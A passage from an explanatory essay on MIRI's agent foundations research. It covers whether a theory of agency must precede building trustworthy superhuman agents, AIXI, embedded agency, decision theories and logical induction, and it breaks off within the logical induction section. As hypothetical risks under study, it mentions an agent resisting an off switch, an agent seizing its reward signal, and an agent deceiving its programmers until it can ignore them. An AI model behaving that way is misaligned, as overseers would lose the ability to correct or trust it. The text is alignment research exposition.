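# Do reliable superhuman agents require a theory of agency before engineering?

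## What is the claim that theory must come first?

In artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. A chess program that picks moves to win is a narrow agent. A program that ran a company's purchasing for a year, bargaining with suppliers and changing its plans when a shipment failed to arrive, would be a much broader one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a proposal for building AI that is deliberately not an agent, lists three properties of agents: intelligence, which covers both gaining knowledge and applying it; affordances, or means of affecting the world; and goal-directedness. A superhuman agent is one that is smarter than the best humans in practically every field.

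In December 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, released a research agenda on reliable superhuman agents. MIRI argued that building first and testing afterwards would not produce an agent that people could trust. Researchers would first have to work out, preferably in mathematics, what it means for an agent to reason and decide well. AI companies have since built agents without that mathematics, and researchers still disagree about whether MIRI was wrong.

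Trust here depends on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its operators intend. A capable agent is not necessarily aligned, since it may be very good at reaching goals that nobody wanted it to have.

Most AI systems today are built with machine learning. A programmer who wants software that recognises cats in photographs can't write the rule by hand, because nobody can state in terms of pixels what a cat looks like. Instead, the programmer collects labelled photographs and writes a procedure that searches for a rule to fit them. This search, called training, usually adjusts a neural network, which is a large mathematical function made of simple units connected by numerical weights. Training changes the weights in small steps toward outputs that match the labels or, for a system that acts, earn more of a numerical reward. The resulting network recognises cats, but the programmer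 has no written account of how it does so. A learned system, in this sense, is one whose designers wrote the training procedure but not the internal reasoning.

### MIRI's 2014 agenda

MIRI's stated mission is to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact. In July 2015, its research team had only three people, according to *MIRI's Approach* (MIRI, 2015). Two MIRI researchers, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, wrote the agenda, first titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014). In a 2016 update to its announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, MIRI retitled the paper *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning. Springer published it as a book chapter in 2017.

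Highly reliable agent designs (HRAD), one of the agenda's three parts, is research on how to make an agent that dependably pursues whatever goals its makers give it, even in situations they never imagined. Its aim is a complete description, in principle, of the basics of reasoning and decision-making.

Error tolerance assumes that developers will get something wrong in early versions and will need to fix it. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an off switch. An agent trying to finish its task has a reason to keep people from pressing the switch, while an agent that prefers being off has a reason to get someone to press it. They wanted preferences that would make the agent shut down when the switch was pressed, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press, but they knew of only a partial solution.

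Value specification is the problem of giving a system the right goals. A system told to cure cancer might steal resources and kidnap test subjects, because the people who set the goal took "without doing anything bad" for granted and left it out. Learning values from examples can also go wrong. If the training data label happy people as good and suffering people as bad, the simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good, and an agent could satisfy that rule by making puppets.

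Soares and Fallenstein gave more space to highly reliable agent designs than to the other two parts of their programme combined, although one might expect value specification to be central. This was partly because they saw the most questions there that a mathematician could start on at once. They also put this work first because finding a good goal for an agent achieves nothing if its architecture cannot steer dependably towards any goal. An architecture is the overall plan by which an agent represents the world, predicts what its actions would do and chooses among them.

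MIRI illustrated the point with a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories and given the goal of making the universe contain as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four others. Nobody could write that program, even if it were allowed to be extremely inefficient. Since the task involves no human values and computing power is not in short supply, MIRI concluded that some basic understanding of how to pursue a goal in the real world was missing, and that work on highly reliable agent design should supply it.

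The agenda divides this research into four problems:

- Realistic world-models: how can an agent learn about, and pursue goals in, a world that contains the agent itself?
- Decision theory: what makes one of the available actions the best one?
- Logical uncertainty: how should an agent reason about statements that already follow from what it knows but that it has not yet worked out?
- Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge: how can an agent have good grounds for trusting a smarter successor whose particular actions it cannot predict?

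Soares and Fallenstein chose their topics by four tests. Researchers had to be able to make progress on each topic immediately, other researchers could not already be working on it, and it had to help with building aligned systems in particular. They left out the formal verification of programs, which they thought crucial, because many people were already working on it. The fourth test was that nobody could safely hand the problem to an AI. A capable AI could improve its own vision, and most goals would give it a reason to. But it would be unsafe to ask an AI how to stop AIs from deceiving their programmers if that AI had a motive to deceive them.

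### A strong claim and a weak one

These documents make two claims, one much stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that a theory of agency, meaning a general and ideally mathematical account of how agents reason, decide and pursue goals, would make aligned systems easier to build. The stronger one, the foundations-first claim, is that nobody can build a trustworthy superhuman agent until such a theory is largely complete.

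Soares and Fallenstein make both the weaker and the stronger claim, and their wording varies enough that it is hard to attribute one fixed position to them. In their introduction, they say only that the research will make alignment "easier". Later, discussing applications where mistakes can cost lives, they write in the original version that "it is crucial that the theory come first". The retitled version softens this to "certain theoretical insights", and it expects the work to make aligned systems "markedly" rather than "drastically" easier to design. The introduction, as MIRI quoted it at the release, calls a solid theoretical understanding "necessary" for justified confidence in an agent, while the retitled paper calls a formal understanding "important". In *MIRI’s New Technical Research Agenda*, a guest post for the Future of Life Institute, Soares (2015) wrote that the research problems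 "must be solved" before anyone could build reliably aligned systems.

 The strong reading is the one worth testing, since few people would object to the weak one.

What the strong claim requires depends on what it takes to understand a system. Soares and Fallenstein ask for a precise statement of the problem the system is meant to solve and an explanation of why this particular system should be expected to solve it. The explanation has to wait until the system exists, but the problem can be stated beforehand, and that statement is the theory they wanted first.

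The claim allows that people might build a superhuman agent with no theory at all. Soares and Fallenstein thought a pile of poorly understood heuristics might well reach superintelligence, but that its makers would then be unlikely to align it. MIRI meant the theory to supply concepts for judging practical designs, not to be run as a program. In the online discussion of *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a defender of the agenda replied that theory alone would not be enough and that experiments would have to come both before and after it. The theory also need not be complete, since early AI systems could do some of the remaining work if people had reason to trust them.

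How much theory, then, and of what kind? Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, collected the justifications that people had given for the research and found four. The modest one, "incidental utility", is the weak claim: the work teaches something relevant to safety, whatever its rank among other projects. Each of the other three makes alignment impossible without the research, but they ask for different products:

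| Case for the research | What the research has to deliver |
|---|---|
| Deconfusion | Enough clarity about agency to think straight about alignment, with or without an exact theory |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one aligned agent from the ground up |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, however its makers built it |

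Precise specification needs a theory that lets people understand and predict, to a satisfying degree, how at least one advanced AI system will act, and the designers may choose which system. Prediction needs a theory that does this for every advanced AI system, including neural networks whose inner workings nobody understands. If companies create superhuman agents by training networks, a theory that covers only agents built from the ground up protects people only if somebody builds one of those instead.

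Rice and Manheim also found that advocates of the research had used more than one of these arguments, or had not made clear which they meant. An objection that defeats one argument may therefore not affect another. For instance, showing that agency has no exact theory would weaken the arguments based on precise specification and prediction, but a defender of deconfusion could still maintain their position.

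### Why starting from theory looked reasonable

In 2014 nobody knew what kind of system would reach human-level intelligence. Neural networks had recently become the best tool for recognising objects in photographs, but the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came three years later.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 that shows how open the question was. They asked four groups of researchers which approaches might contribute most to a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose any number of approaches, but none was chosen by half of them. Cognitive science was the most common choice at 47.9%, while 39.6% chose artificial neural networks, 35.5% large datasets and 21.3% logic-based systems. Methods "currently completely unknown" were chosen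 by 32.5%. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of such a machine by 2040.

The respondents were not a representative sample of the field. Only 170 of 549 people replied, and 72 of them had attended conferences on general AI or its risks. Just 29 came from the list of the hundred most-cited AI authors. But the groups gave similar answers about approaches, except that 46% of the conference group and none of the most-cited authors selected copying a human brain in software. The uncertainty was therefore not simply a result of combining groups with opposing views.

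On the page for its agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI explained that it was working on formal foundations because so little was known about the design of future systems, and safety work on one architecture would be wasted if developers adopted another. In the discussion of the agenda's release, a commenter asked when MIRI would engage with the projects then aiming at general intelligence, such as CogPrime and SOAR, which combined many reasoning and learning methods in one design. The reply described CogPrime and similar projects as useful tools that were unlikely to grow into general intelligence, so practical safety work on them would probably not carry over. That judgement has held up. The reply also expressed doubt that deeper neural networks would be enough, which looks much less plausible now that large neural networks underlie all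 the leading AI systems.

Not knowing which architecture will be built is a good argument for the weak claim, because studying what all the candidates have in common is then sensible. But it gives the strong claim almost no support, since it is no reason to think that only a general theory could make the machine safe. When Soares and Fallenstein considered the worry that their work might prove irrelevant, they answered that any work done in advance carries this risk and that starting early was still prudent. This is a reason to bet on early work, but showing that theory is necessary requires separate premises, chiefly about why testing would fail for agents of this kind.

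By 2016 some at MIRI were also willing to base research on a guess about the architecture of future AI. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed eight research areas for aligning learning systems. The working assumption in a MIRI talk on that agenda, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, was that future AI would resemble more powerful versions of the machine learning of the day. MIRI continued its foundations research alongside this agenda, though it later moved away from the area, as *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) records.

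### What would count for and against the claim

The clearest refutation of the claim would be a trustworthy superhuman agent, along with good reasons to trust it that do not depend on a theory of agency. A long record of good behaviour in tests would not satisfy defenders of the claim, because they hold that such a record is weak evidence of what a superhuman agent will do outside the tests. This makes the claim hard to refute by observation, so its defenders need to say what other evidence they would accept.

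Weaker agents can also provide evidence, though it is less direct. The claim would be less plausible if ordinary engineering made agents steadily more reliable as they grew more capable, in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones, or if researchers learned to inspect a trained network closely enough to justify confidence in it. The claim would be more plausible if agents that passed their tests kept failing in new settings, if the failures grew more serious with capability, and above all if they came from the gaps in understanding that MIRI had named. Other failures would show that reliability is hard, but not that this theory is the remedy.

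The claim that theory must come first can be disputed separately from the claim that it is necessary. One early critic in the release discussion doubted that a useful theory of safety could be developed before the capability existed, and expected the two to develop together. If the important concepts emerge only from work on real systems, a theory of agency might be necessary and still not come before the engineering.

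Finally, a precise theory of agency may not exist. If so, engineers could not build an agent from exact specifications, but it would not follow that they can build a trustworthy one without such a theory. Anyone who still held the strictest form of the claim that theory must come first would have to conclude that nobody can build a trustworthy superhuman agent.

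## Why do standard models of an ideal agent fail for an agent inside the world?

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns about an unknown environment and earns as much reward as it can, with no limit on computing power. But AIXI acts on its world from outside, as a player acts on a video game. Any agent people could build would be an embedded agent, meaning a physical part of the world it reasons about, and smaller than that world. Realistic world-models and decision theory, two of the four problems that MIRI's agenda lists under highly reliable agent designs, come largely from this difference.

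### Solomonoff induction

AIXI predicts using a method based on Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work. A predictor sees one bit at a time from an unknown source and has to guess the next. It considers every program that might be producing the bits and discards those whose output doesn't match the bits seen so far. It gives each remaining program a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits. The probability that the next bit is 0 is the share of the total weight held by programs that output 0 next.

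The weights are less arbitrary than they look. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey from MIRI, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe them as the result of feeding a computer a random program. If a fair coin decides every bit, a given program of length $\ell$ has probability $2^{-\ell}$.

Suppose the bits so far are 010101 and, to keep the sum short, only three programs fit them:

| Program | Length | Weight | Next bit |
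|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 forever | 5 bits | 32/1024 | 0 |
| Print 010101, then only 0s | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 0 |
| Print 010101, then only 1s | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 1 |

The weights add up to 34/1024, and the programs that output 0 next account for 33/1024, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 33/34, or about 97%. If a 1 comes next instead, the predictor rules out the first two programs and assigns all the probability to the third.

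Program lengths depend on the programming language, but this matters little for prediction in the long run. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that any universal language can run programs written in another by using an interpreter of fixed size, which adds only a constant to their length.

Solomonoff induction also guarantees a limit on its error. The mixture gives the data at least $2^{-\ell}$ times the probability that any one program of length $\ell$ gives them, so its total error, measured in bits of surprise, exceeds that program's by at most $\ell$, however long the sequence. In the example, its total error is at most 5 bits more than that of somebody who knew from the start that the rule was to repeat 01.

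Nobody can compute this mixture. It covers every program, including programs that contain reasoning agents of their own, and no general procedure can determine whether a program that has run for a long time without printing anything will ever print its next bit. A computer can approach the right weights from below by running more programs for longer, but it can't calculate how close the approximation is.

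Soares and Fallenstein admired this work because it gives exact answers to three questions. The possible worlds are those that a program can generate, shorter programs are more likely at the outset, and a reasoner is scored by how well it predicts. They wanted equally exact answers for an agent inside the world.

### AIXI's formula

Hutter added actions and rewards. At each step the agent sends out an action $a$ and gets back an observation $o$ and a reward $r$. At step $k$, with $m$ as the last step that counts, AIXI chooses

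$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\, =\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right:

- The last sum is Solomonoff's weighting. $U$ is a universal computer and $q$ is a program for the environment. The sum takes in every $q$ that would return exactly these observations and rewards in reply to these actions. The steps before $k$ hold what really happened, so programs that get the past wrong contribute nothing.
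- The square bracket is the total reward from now until step $m$ in one imagined future.
- Each sum over $o$ and $r$ adds up the replies that the environment might give at that step.
- Each max takes the best action at a later step, given everything the agent would have seen by then.
- The arg max at the front returns the best present action itself, where a max would return its score.

Suppose AIXI has one step left, a choice between two buttons, and two programs that fit its past observations. The first program, with weight 32/1024, gives a reward of 1 for the left button and 0 for the right. The second, with weight 1/1024, gives 0 for the left and 10 for the right. The weighted reward is 32/1024 for the left button and 10/1024 for the right, so AIXI presses the left. It would press the right if the second program gave a reward of 40 for it. With more steps left, AIXI may use some of them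 to find out which program is correct, because later choices can depend on what it learns.

The guarantees for AIXI's actions are weaker than those for its predictions. Demski and Garrabrant point out that AIXI earns the highest expected reward if its environment is a random draw from Solomonoff's weights, but this is close to a restatement of its definition. A variant that randomises its actions does as well as possible in the long run in any environment that a computer with a supply of coin flips could simulate. Both results assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Statisticians call this assumption realizability, and game theorists call it a grain of truth.

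### What breaks when the agent is part of the world

That assumption fails when AIXI is part of the world. Every hypothesis on its list is a computable environment, but AIXI is uncomputable, so the list includes no world that contains AIXI itself or a second AIXI.

A computable agent faces the same difficulty. A full model of its world would include a full model of itself, which would have to be as big as the whole agent. A real agent therefore can't store even one complete description of its world, let alone a list of them. The bound on prediction error still holds, but Demski and Garrabrant list much else that can fail. The agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, its stated probabilities may not match how often things happen, and its estimates of hidden quantities may be badly wrong.

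Another failure is to assume that the agent will continue unchanged. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as a dualist, meaning that nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy, its rule for choosing actions. AIXI's formula takes a max over actions at every later step, so it evaluates each plan as though AIXI will still be there, choosing the best action in the same way.

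Suppose a robot running AIXI is about to cut its own power cable. Some program $q$ may describe a world where rewards stop after the cut, or may stop producing output. But no program can describe a world in which the cut stops the robot from choosing actions, or in which a technician edits the robot's code so that it chooses differently from then on. The robot might learn from experience that certain actions lead to low reward, but not if its first mistake destroys it.

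MIRI wanted the theory for its concepts, so these objections are not about AIXI being too slow to run. Demski and Garrabrant grant that AIXI explains part of what real agents do, namely revising beliefs over a good enough set of hypotheses. But they argue that an embedded agent must also solve problems that a faster approximation of AIXI would not address.

Naturalized induction is the task of answering Solomonoff's three questions again for an agent inside its world: which environments contain a given algorithm, what it means for one of them to be simpler than another, and how the agent should be scored. Soares and Fallenstein, who credit the term to a 2013 work by Bensinger, leave these questions open in their agenda.

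The most obvious repair is to let the agent predict its own actions in the same way as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter call this design joint AIXI and prove that it can fail in a very easy environment, where the reward at each step is a copy of the action just taken. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to this pattern of copying shrinks towards zero, whereas the probability that ordinary AIXI gives to it stays above a fixed level. The proof relies on an adversary picking an uncomputable sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence itself, and nobody has shown that it would fail in use. They also show that joint AIXI can learn any deterministic environment if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

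### Finding the diamonds

AIXI's goal is also a problem, because the reward it maximizes is part of what it observes. Soares and Fallenstein expected such an agent to seize control of its observations. A robot that gets reward whenever its camera shows a diamond would get the same reward from a photograph of one held in front of the lens. In their view, punishing the robot for tampering would only give it a reason to deceive and placate its programmers until it was powerful enough to ignore them. They therefore wanted to judge an agent by what happens in the world, which requires a way to identify the things its goal refers to within its model of the world.

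They called this ontology identification, an ontology being the set of things a model treats as real. In the agenda's example, an agent has to make as much diamond as possible. At first its best model might be a program that simulates atoms as small balls and lists the element and bonds of each. Scoring a plan is then easy, because a routine can count the carbon atoms on the list that are bonded to four other carbon atoms.

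Then the agent learns some physics, and a program that simulates quantum mechanics predicts its observations better. This program computes a wavefunction instead of keeping a list of atoms, and finding an atom in the wavefunction requires knowing what pattern to look for. The old routine might return zero for every plan, leaving the agent no reason to prefer one over another. Or it might find something in the new program's memory laid out like the old list, and the agent would try to produce more of whatever that was.

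Human chemists went through the same change in physics and still know what a diamond is. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that people manage this because they value things that exist only in high-level models, such as tables and chairs, and can keep those models when their theory of the underlying physics changes. But Demski and Garrabrant have no general account of how an agent should connect its models at different levels, or of what should happen to its values if the high-level model also changed. It is therefore risky for a builder to define a goal by the variables of one particular model.

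### What would happen if the agent acted differently?

In decision theory, an agent lists its available actions, works out what would happen after each, and takes the best. Soares and Fallenstein saw a difficulty with the second step when the agent is part of the world. A deterministic program in a deterministic world will take exactly one action. To compare that action with another, the agent has to imagine a world in which its code produces an output that it does not actually produce.

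Their example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Two copies of one program run in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect without communicating. Say each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Under causal decision theory, an agent counts only what its action can physically cause. It can't affect the other room, so it treats the copy's choice as fixed, with some probability $p$ that the copy cooperates. Under evidential decision theory, the agent judges each action by the outcome it would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. Since the copy always does the same, learning "I cooperated" means learning that both did. Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI set out in 2017, the agent asks which output of its decision procedure would be best, given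 that every instance of the procedure will produce the same output.

| Decision theory | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 3p | 4p + 1 | Defect |
| Evidential | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Functional | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |

The causal agent defects whatever $p$ is, since defecting is always worth $p + 1$ more than cooperating. Two causal agents therefore get 1 point each, while the other kinds get 3.

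Defenders of causal decision theory can deny that this is a fault in the theory, since the choice has no effect on the other room and defecting adds points whatever the copy has done. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a mathematical paper mostly from Google with Hutter as a co-author, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues accept the causal theory for an agent that is separate from what it models. But when an agent is inside the world, they argue, its deliberation is one more event in that world, and treating it as an intervention from outside throws away good evidence about what similar agents will do. Soares and Fallenstein went further and called defection a mistake. They thought causal reasoning was good enough to support a superintelligence, which might then systematically act badly even if its goals were good.

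The evidential and functional theories differ over whether the source of a correlation matters. Suppose the other player matches the agent's choice only 98% of the time. For the evidential agent, cooperating is worth 0.98 × 3 = 2.94 and defecting is worth 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.08, so it still cooperates, as it would at any match rate above 5/7. The functional agent's decision depends on why the choices match. If the other player runs the same procedure on slightly faulty hardware, the functional agent cooperates too. If the other player runs an unrelated procedure and the choices match only because of a shared background, the functional agent defects, because changing its own procedure's output would not change the other player's choice.

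Functional decision theory assumes that the agent can tell which other processes depend on its procedure, and that there is a fact about what would follow if the procedure returned a different output. Researchers call statements about such cases logical counterfactuals, and nobody has a satisfactory mathematical definition of them. One question in the agenda is whether the same algorithm written in another programming language counts as a copy, and there is no formula for deciding this. Nobody can say how much computation the general theory needs, because there is no general algorithm to run. A builder can apply the theory by hand where the copies are known in advance, for instance by treating all the instances of one program as making a single choice.

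A related difficulty arises when an agent acts on information. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If she draws a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar each time she draws one, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. So the better policy requires her to hide a low card even when showing it would cost her nothing.

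Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, from 2009, gets this right by having the agent do whatever its earlier self would have committed to before seeing anything. But the earlier self would have to foresee every situation that could arise, which an agent smaller than its world cannot do.

### The five-and-ten problem

Self-knowledge can also lead an agent to choose badly when no other agent is involved. Suppose an agent that wants money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Demski and Garrabrant have it search for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. The agent knows its own source code and that of its world, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes.

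No sensible proof favours the five. Yet if the search runs long enough, the agent takes it. Let P be the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a proof of P exists. The agent's search will find it.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the five, and the world pays out 5. The first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the ten. In logic, an "if" sentence with a false condition is true whatever follows it, so the second half of P is true as well.
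4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this much by reading its own code.
5. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, any system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
6. So a proof of P exists, the search finds it, and the agent takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the ten because it has proved that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing, which is true only because it never takes the ten. More thinking doesn't help, since the reasoning contains no error to correct.

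Each of the obvious repairs has a problem. The agent could examine short proofs first, and in this simple world it would then take the ten. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they stay short when the world becomes harder to predict, while legitimate proofs get longer. The agent could use probabilities instead of proofs, but if it is certain that it will take the five, the probability of any outcome given that it takes the ten is zero divided by zero. To avoid this, it could assign a small probability to a cosmic ray flipping a bit in its circuits and making it take the ten. But when it considered taking the ten, it would then imagine a world where its circuits are damaged, and it might avoid the ten for that reason.

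Forcing the agent to occasionally try each action at random works better, because the agent learns what really happens. But an action taken at random can have a different result from the same action taken as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The applicant might get away with one unpredictable theft, but the interviewer wouldn't hire an applicant whose policy is to steal.

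Demski and Garrabrant say they are not predicting that intelligent machines will have trouble inferring their own actions. People have no difficulty taking the ten. They use the example to show that nobody can write down what people are doing when they consider an option they won't take. This is indirect evidence for the foundations-first claim, because it establishes a gap in theory, and a separate argument would have to show that the gap makes real agents unreliable.

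Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein report work from 2014 by Mihály Bárász and others on programs that read each other's source code before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. One such program cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will. If it meets a copy of itself, a proof that both cooperate would cause both to cooperate, and by Löb's theorem that proof exists. Some of these programs cooperate robustly, and no opponent can exploit them. The work assumes that the players can read each other's code and have time to search for proofs. The team also released a working implementation in the programming language Haskell.

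### Reflective oracles

The grain-of-truth problem is especially severe for agents that learn about each other. Suppose two agents each start with a list of strategies that the other might be using, and each works out its best reply. That reply may not be on the other agent's list. Adding it changes the other agent's beliefs and therefore its best reply, which may now be missing from the first agent's list. If the agents try to simulate each other instead, neither simulation ever finishes.

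In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around this problem using reflective oracles. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A standard halting oracle can determine whether ordinary programs halt, but not whether programs that consult the oracle do. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult that same oracle. Each question is whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability greater than a number $q$. The oracle must answer correctly if the probability is above or below $q$, and may answer at random if it is exactly $q$.

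The random answers prevent contradictions. For example, a program can query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A fixed answer would always be wrong, because the program would never output 1 if the oracle always answered yes, and would always output 1 if the oracle always answered no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

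Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used these oracles to build a reflective version of AIXI, which is one of the programs on its own list of hypotheses. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein then proved that some reflective oracles are limit computable. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) explains that this means a program can work towards the answer forever, and can be stopped at any time to give a preliminary answer. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor later extended this result from two possible outputs to any finite number in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025).

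Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an underappreciated approach, and its limit computability is better than anything known for exact AIXI. A builder still can't do much with reflective AIXI, because the user can't tell how far a preliminary answer is from the final one. The model also assumes that every agent has unlimited computing power and knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Logical induction, MIRI's 2016 method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements, drops that assumption. Wyeth and Hutter consider the unlimited computing power a serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat the chance to improve itself.

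### Embedded versions of AIXI

Demski and Garrabrant's survey reorganised the subject around the agent's place in the world. They divide embedded agency into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation (making a smarter successor that keeps the agent's goals) and subsystem alignment (keeping the agent's parts from working against it). They insist that these are views of a single problem. For example, an agent can improve itself because it consists of parts, but those same parts can come to pursue goals of their own. The survey gives builders questions to ask about a design and gave later mathematicians a list of problems to solve, but it proves no theorems and offers no algorithm.

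One line of later work began with Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt, Hutter and others introduced in 2023. It is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It predicts its own future actions and looks only one step ahead for an improvement. Catt and his co-authors showed that it comes to act like AIXI in the long run if its true policy is among those it considers and certain other conditions hold. Reflective oracles can satisfy the first condition. But Meulemans and colleagues proved that this is not enough. For some choices of programming language, an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead never settles on the best response to its own beliefs. The choice of language can therefore determine how an agent acts, even though it does no harm to prediction in the long run.

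*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) modifies Self-AIXI to take a random action with a small fixed probability, and proves that the modified agent comes close to optimal in the long run without relying on the original proof's unjustified assumptions. However, the agent never stops taking random actions, which is tolerable in a game but much less so where one wrong action could wreck the agent or harm somebody.

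Self-AIXI still keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Meulemans and colleagues removed that separation. Their agent's hypotheses are "universes", each a single program that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent can therefore learn about other agents by learning about itself, and vice versa.

Solomonoff's weights make such connections common. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, describing a universe with two copies of it takes perhaps 1,020 bits, because the extra 20 are enough to run the program twice. Describing a universe that pairs it with one particular unrelated agent of the same size takes about 2,000. The universe with the copies therefore starts with roughly $2^{980}$ times the weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that some connection of this kind exists whatever the programming language.

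Their agent cooperates with a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma because considering cooperation shifts its belief towards universes in which agents like it cooperate. This is evidential decision theory, which they present as a way to get much of the promised benefits of functional decision theory without logical counterfactuals. They use either a reflective oracle or a new device, the reflective universal inductor, to let the agent's hypotheses include universes that contain the agent. The inductor answers queries about the agent's own mixture of predictions. They prove that the inductor exists and that its predictions become accurate in every universe among the agent's hypotheses. With suitable planning, several agents of this kind settle into a stable pattern in which each does nearly the best it can given its own beliefs.

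Their agent avoids dividing by zero by giving every action some probability, but its beliefs about untried actions can still be unreasonable. Meulemans and colleagues show that for any fixed policy and environment, some starting beliefs will make the agent follow that policy forever. It might believe that departing from the policy is a sign that it lives in a universe with little reward, and so never depart from it and never find out whether that is true. Such an agent could keep taking the five-dollar bill, as Demski and Garrabrant feared, even without a spurious proof.

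*From AGI to ASI* treats this framework as having addressed the problem that AIXI's hypotheses do not include AIXI itself, which is fair as far as the mathematics goes. But the agents are still uncomputable, as are the universes they reason about, and Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical approximation will probably lose the grain of truth on which their proofs depend. All the agents must also consult the same oracle, which in effect fixes in advance how they will predict one another.

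They do see a likeness to current AI models, many of which learn to predict actions and observations in one stream. A builder could therefore test whether agents built on the same model coordinate with little or no communication. But they acknowledge that it is an open problem whether the usual training of neural networks comes close to the ideal form of prediction. It is also an open problem how an embedded agent could safely rewrite its own decision algorithm or goals while staying faithful to its earlier goals.

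## Can an agent reason well about unproved mathematics and smarter successors?

An agent with limited time has to act on conclusions it hasn't finished working out, and mathematicians are often in the same position. Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) write that they were tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture after this proof, since the conjecture makes the same claim for a distance of two. But they could not use probability theory to work out how much to raise it.

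Someone who knows exactly what program a computer runs may still be unsure of its output. If the input depends on a coin toss they didn't see, they can only settle the question by looking at the coin. If the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, and they haven't done the calculation, they can find the answer just by thinking. This second kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein expected it to affect almost all the reasoning of a superhuman agent, since working out the consequences of a plan takes time even for an agent that knows all the relevant facts.

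Probability theory does not allow uncertainty about whether a provable statement is true. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because in logic any statement implies a provable one. So a reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 has to be equally certain about the digit. The same argument gives every provable statement a probability of 1. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950, and others later proposed applying the rule only after somebody has proved that A implies B. But this does not determine what the probabilities should be before the proof, when a reasoner most needs them.

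### Beliefs as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market. Each sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents on day n means the reasoner gives the sentence a 75% probability on that day.

Alongside the market, a slow deductive process proves theorems and publishes them. For example, by day n it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. A good reasoner should give high prices to provable sentences well before the process proves them.

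A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares. Each day it can use all the prices so far to place orders at the current ones. The time it spends computing its orders for day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, so it can compute for longer each day.

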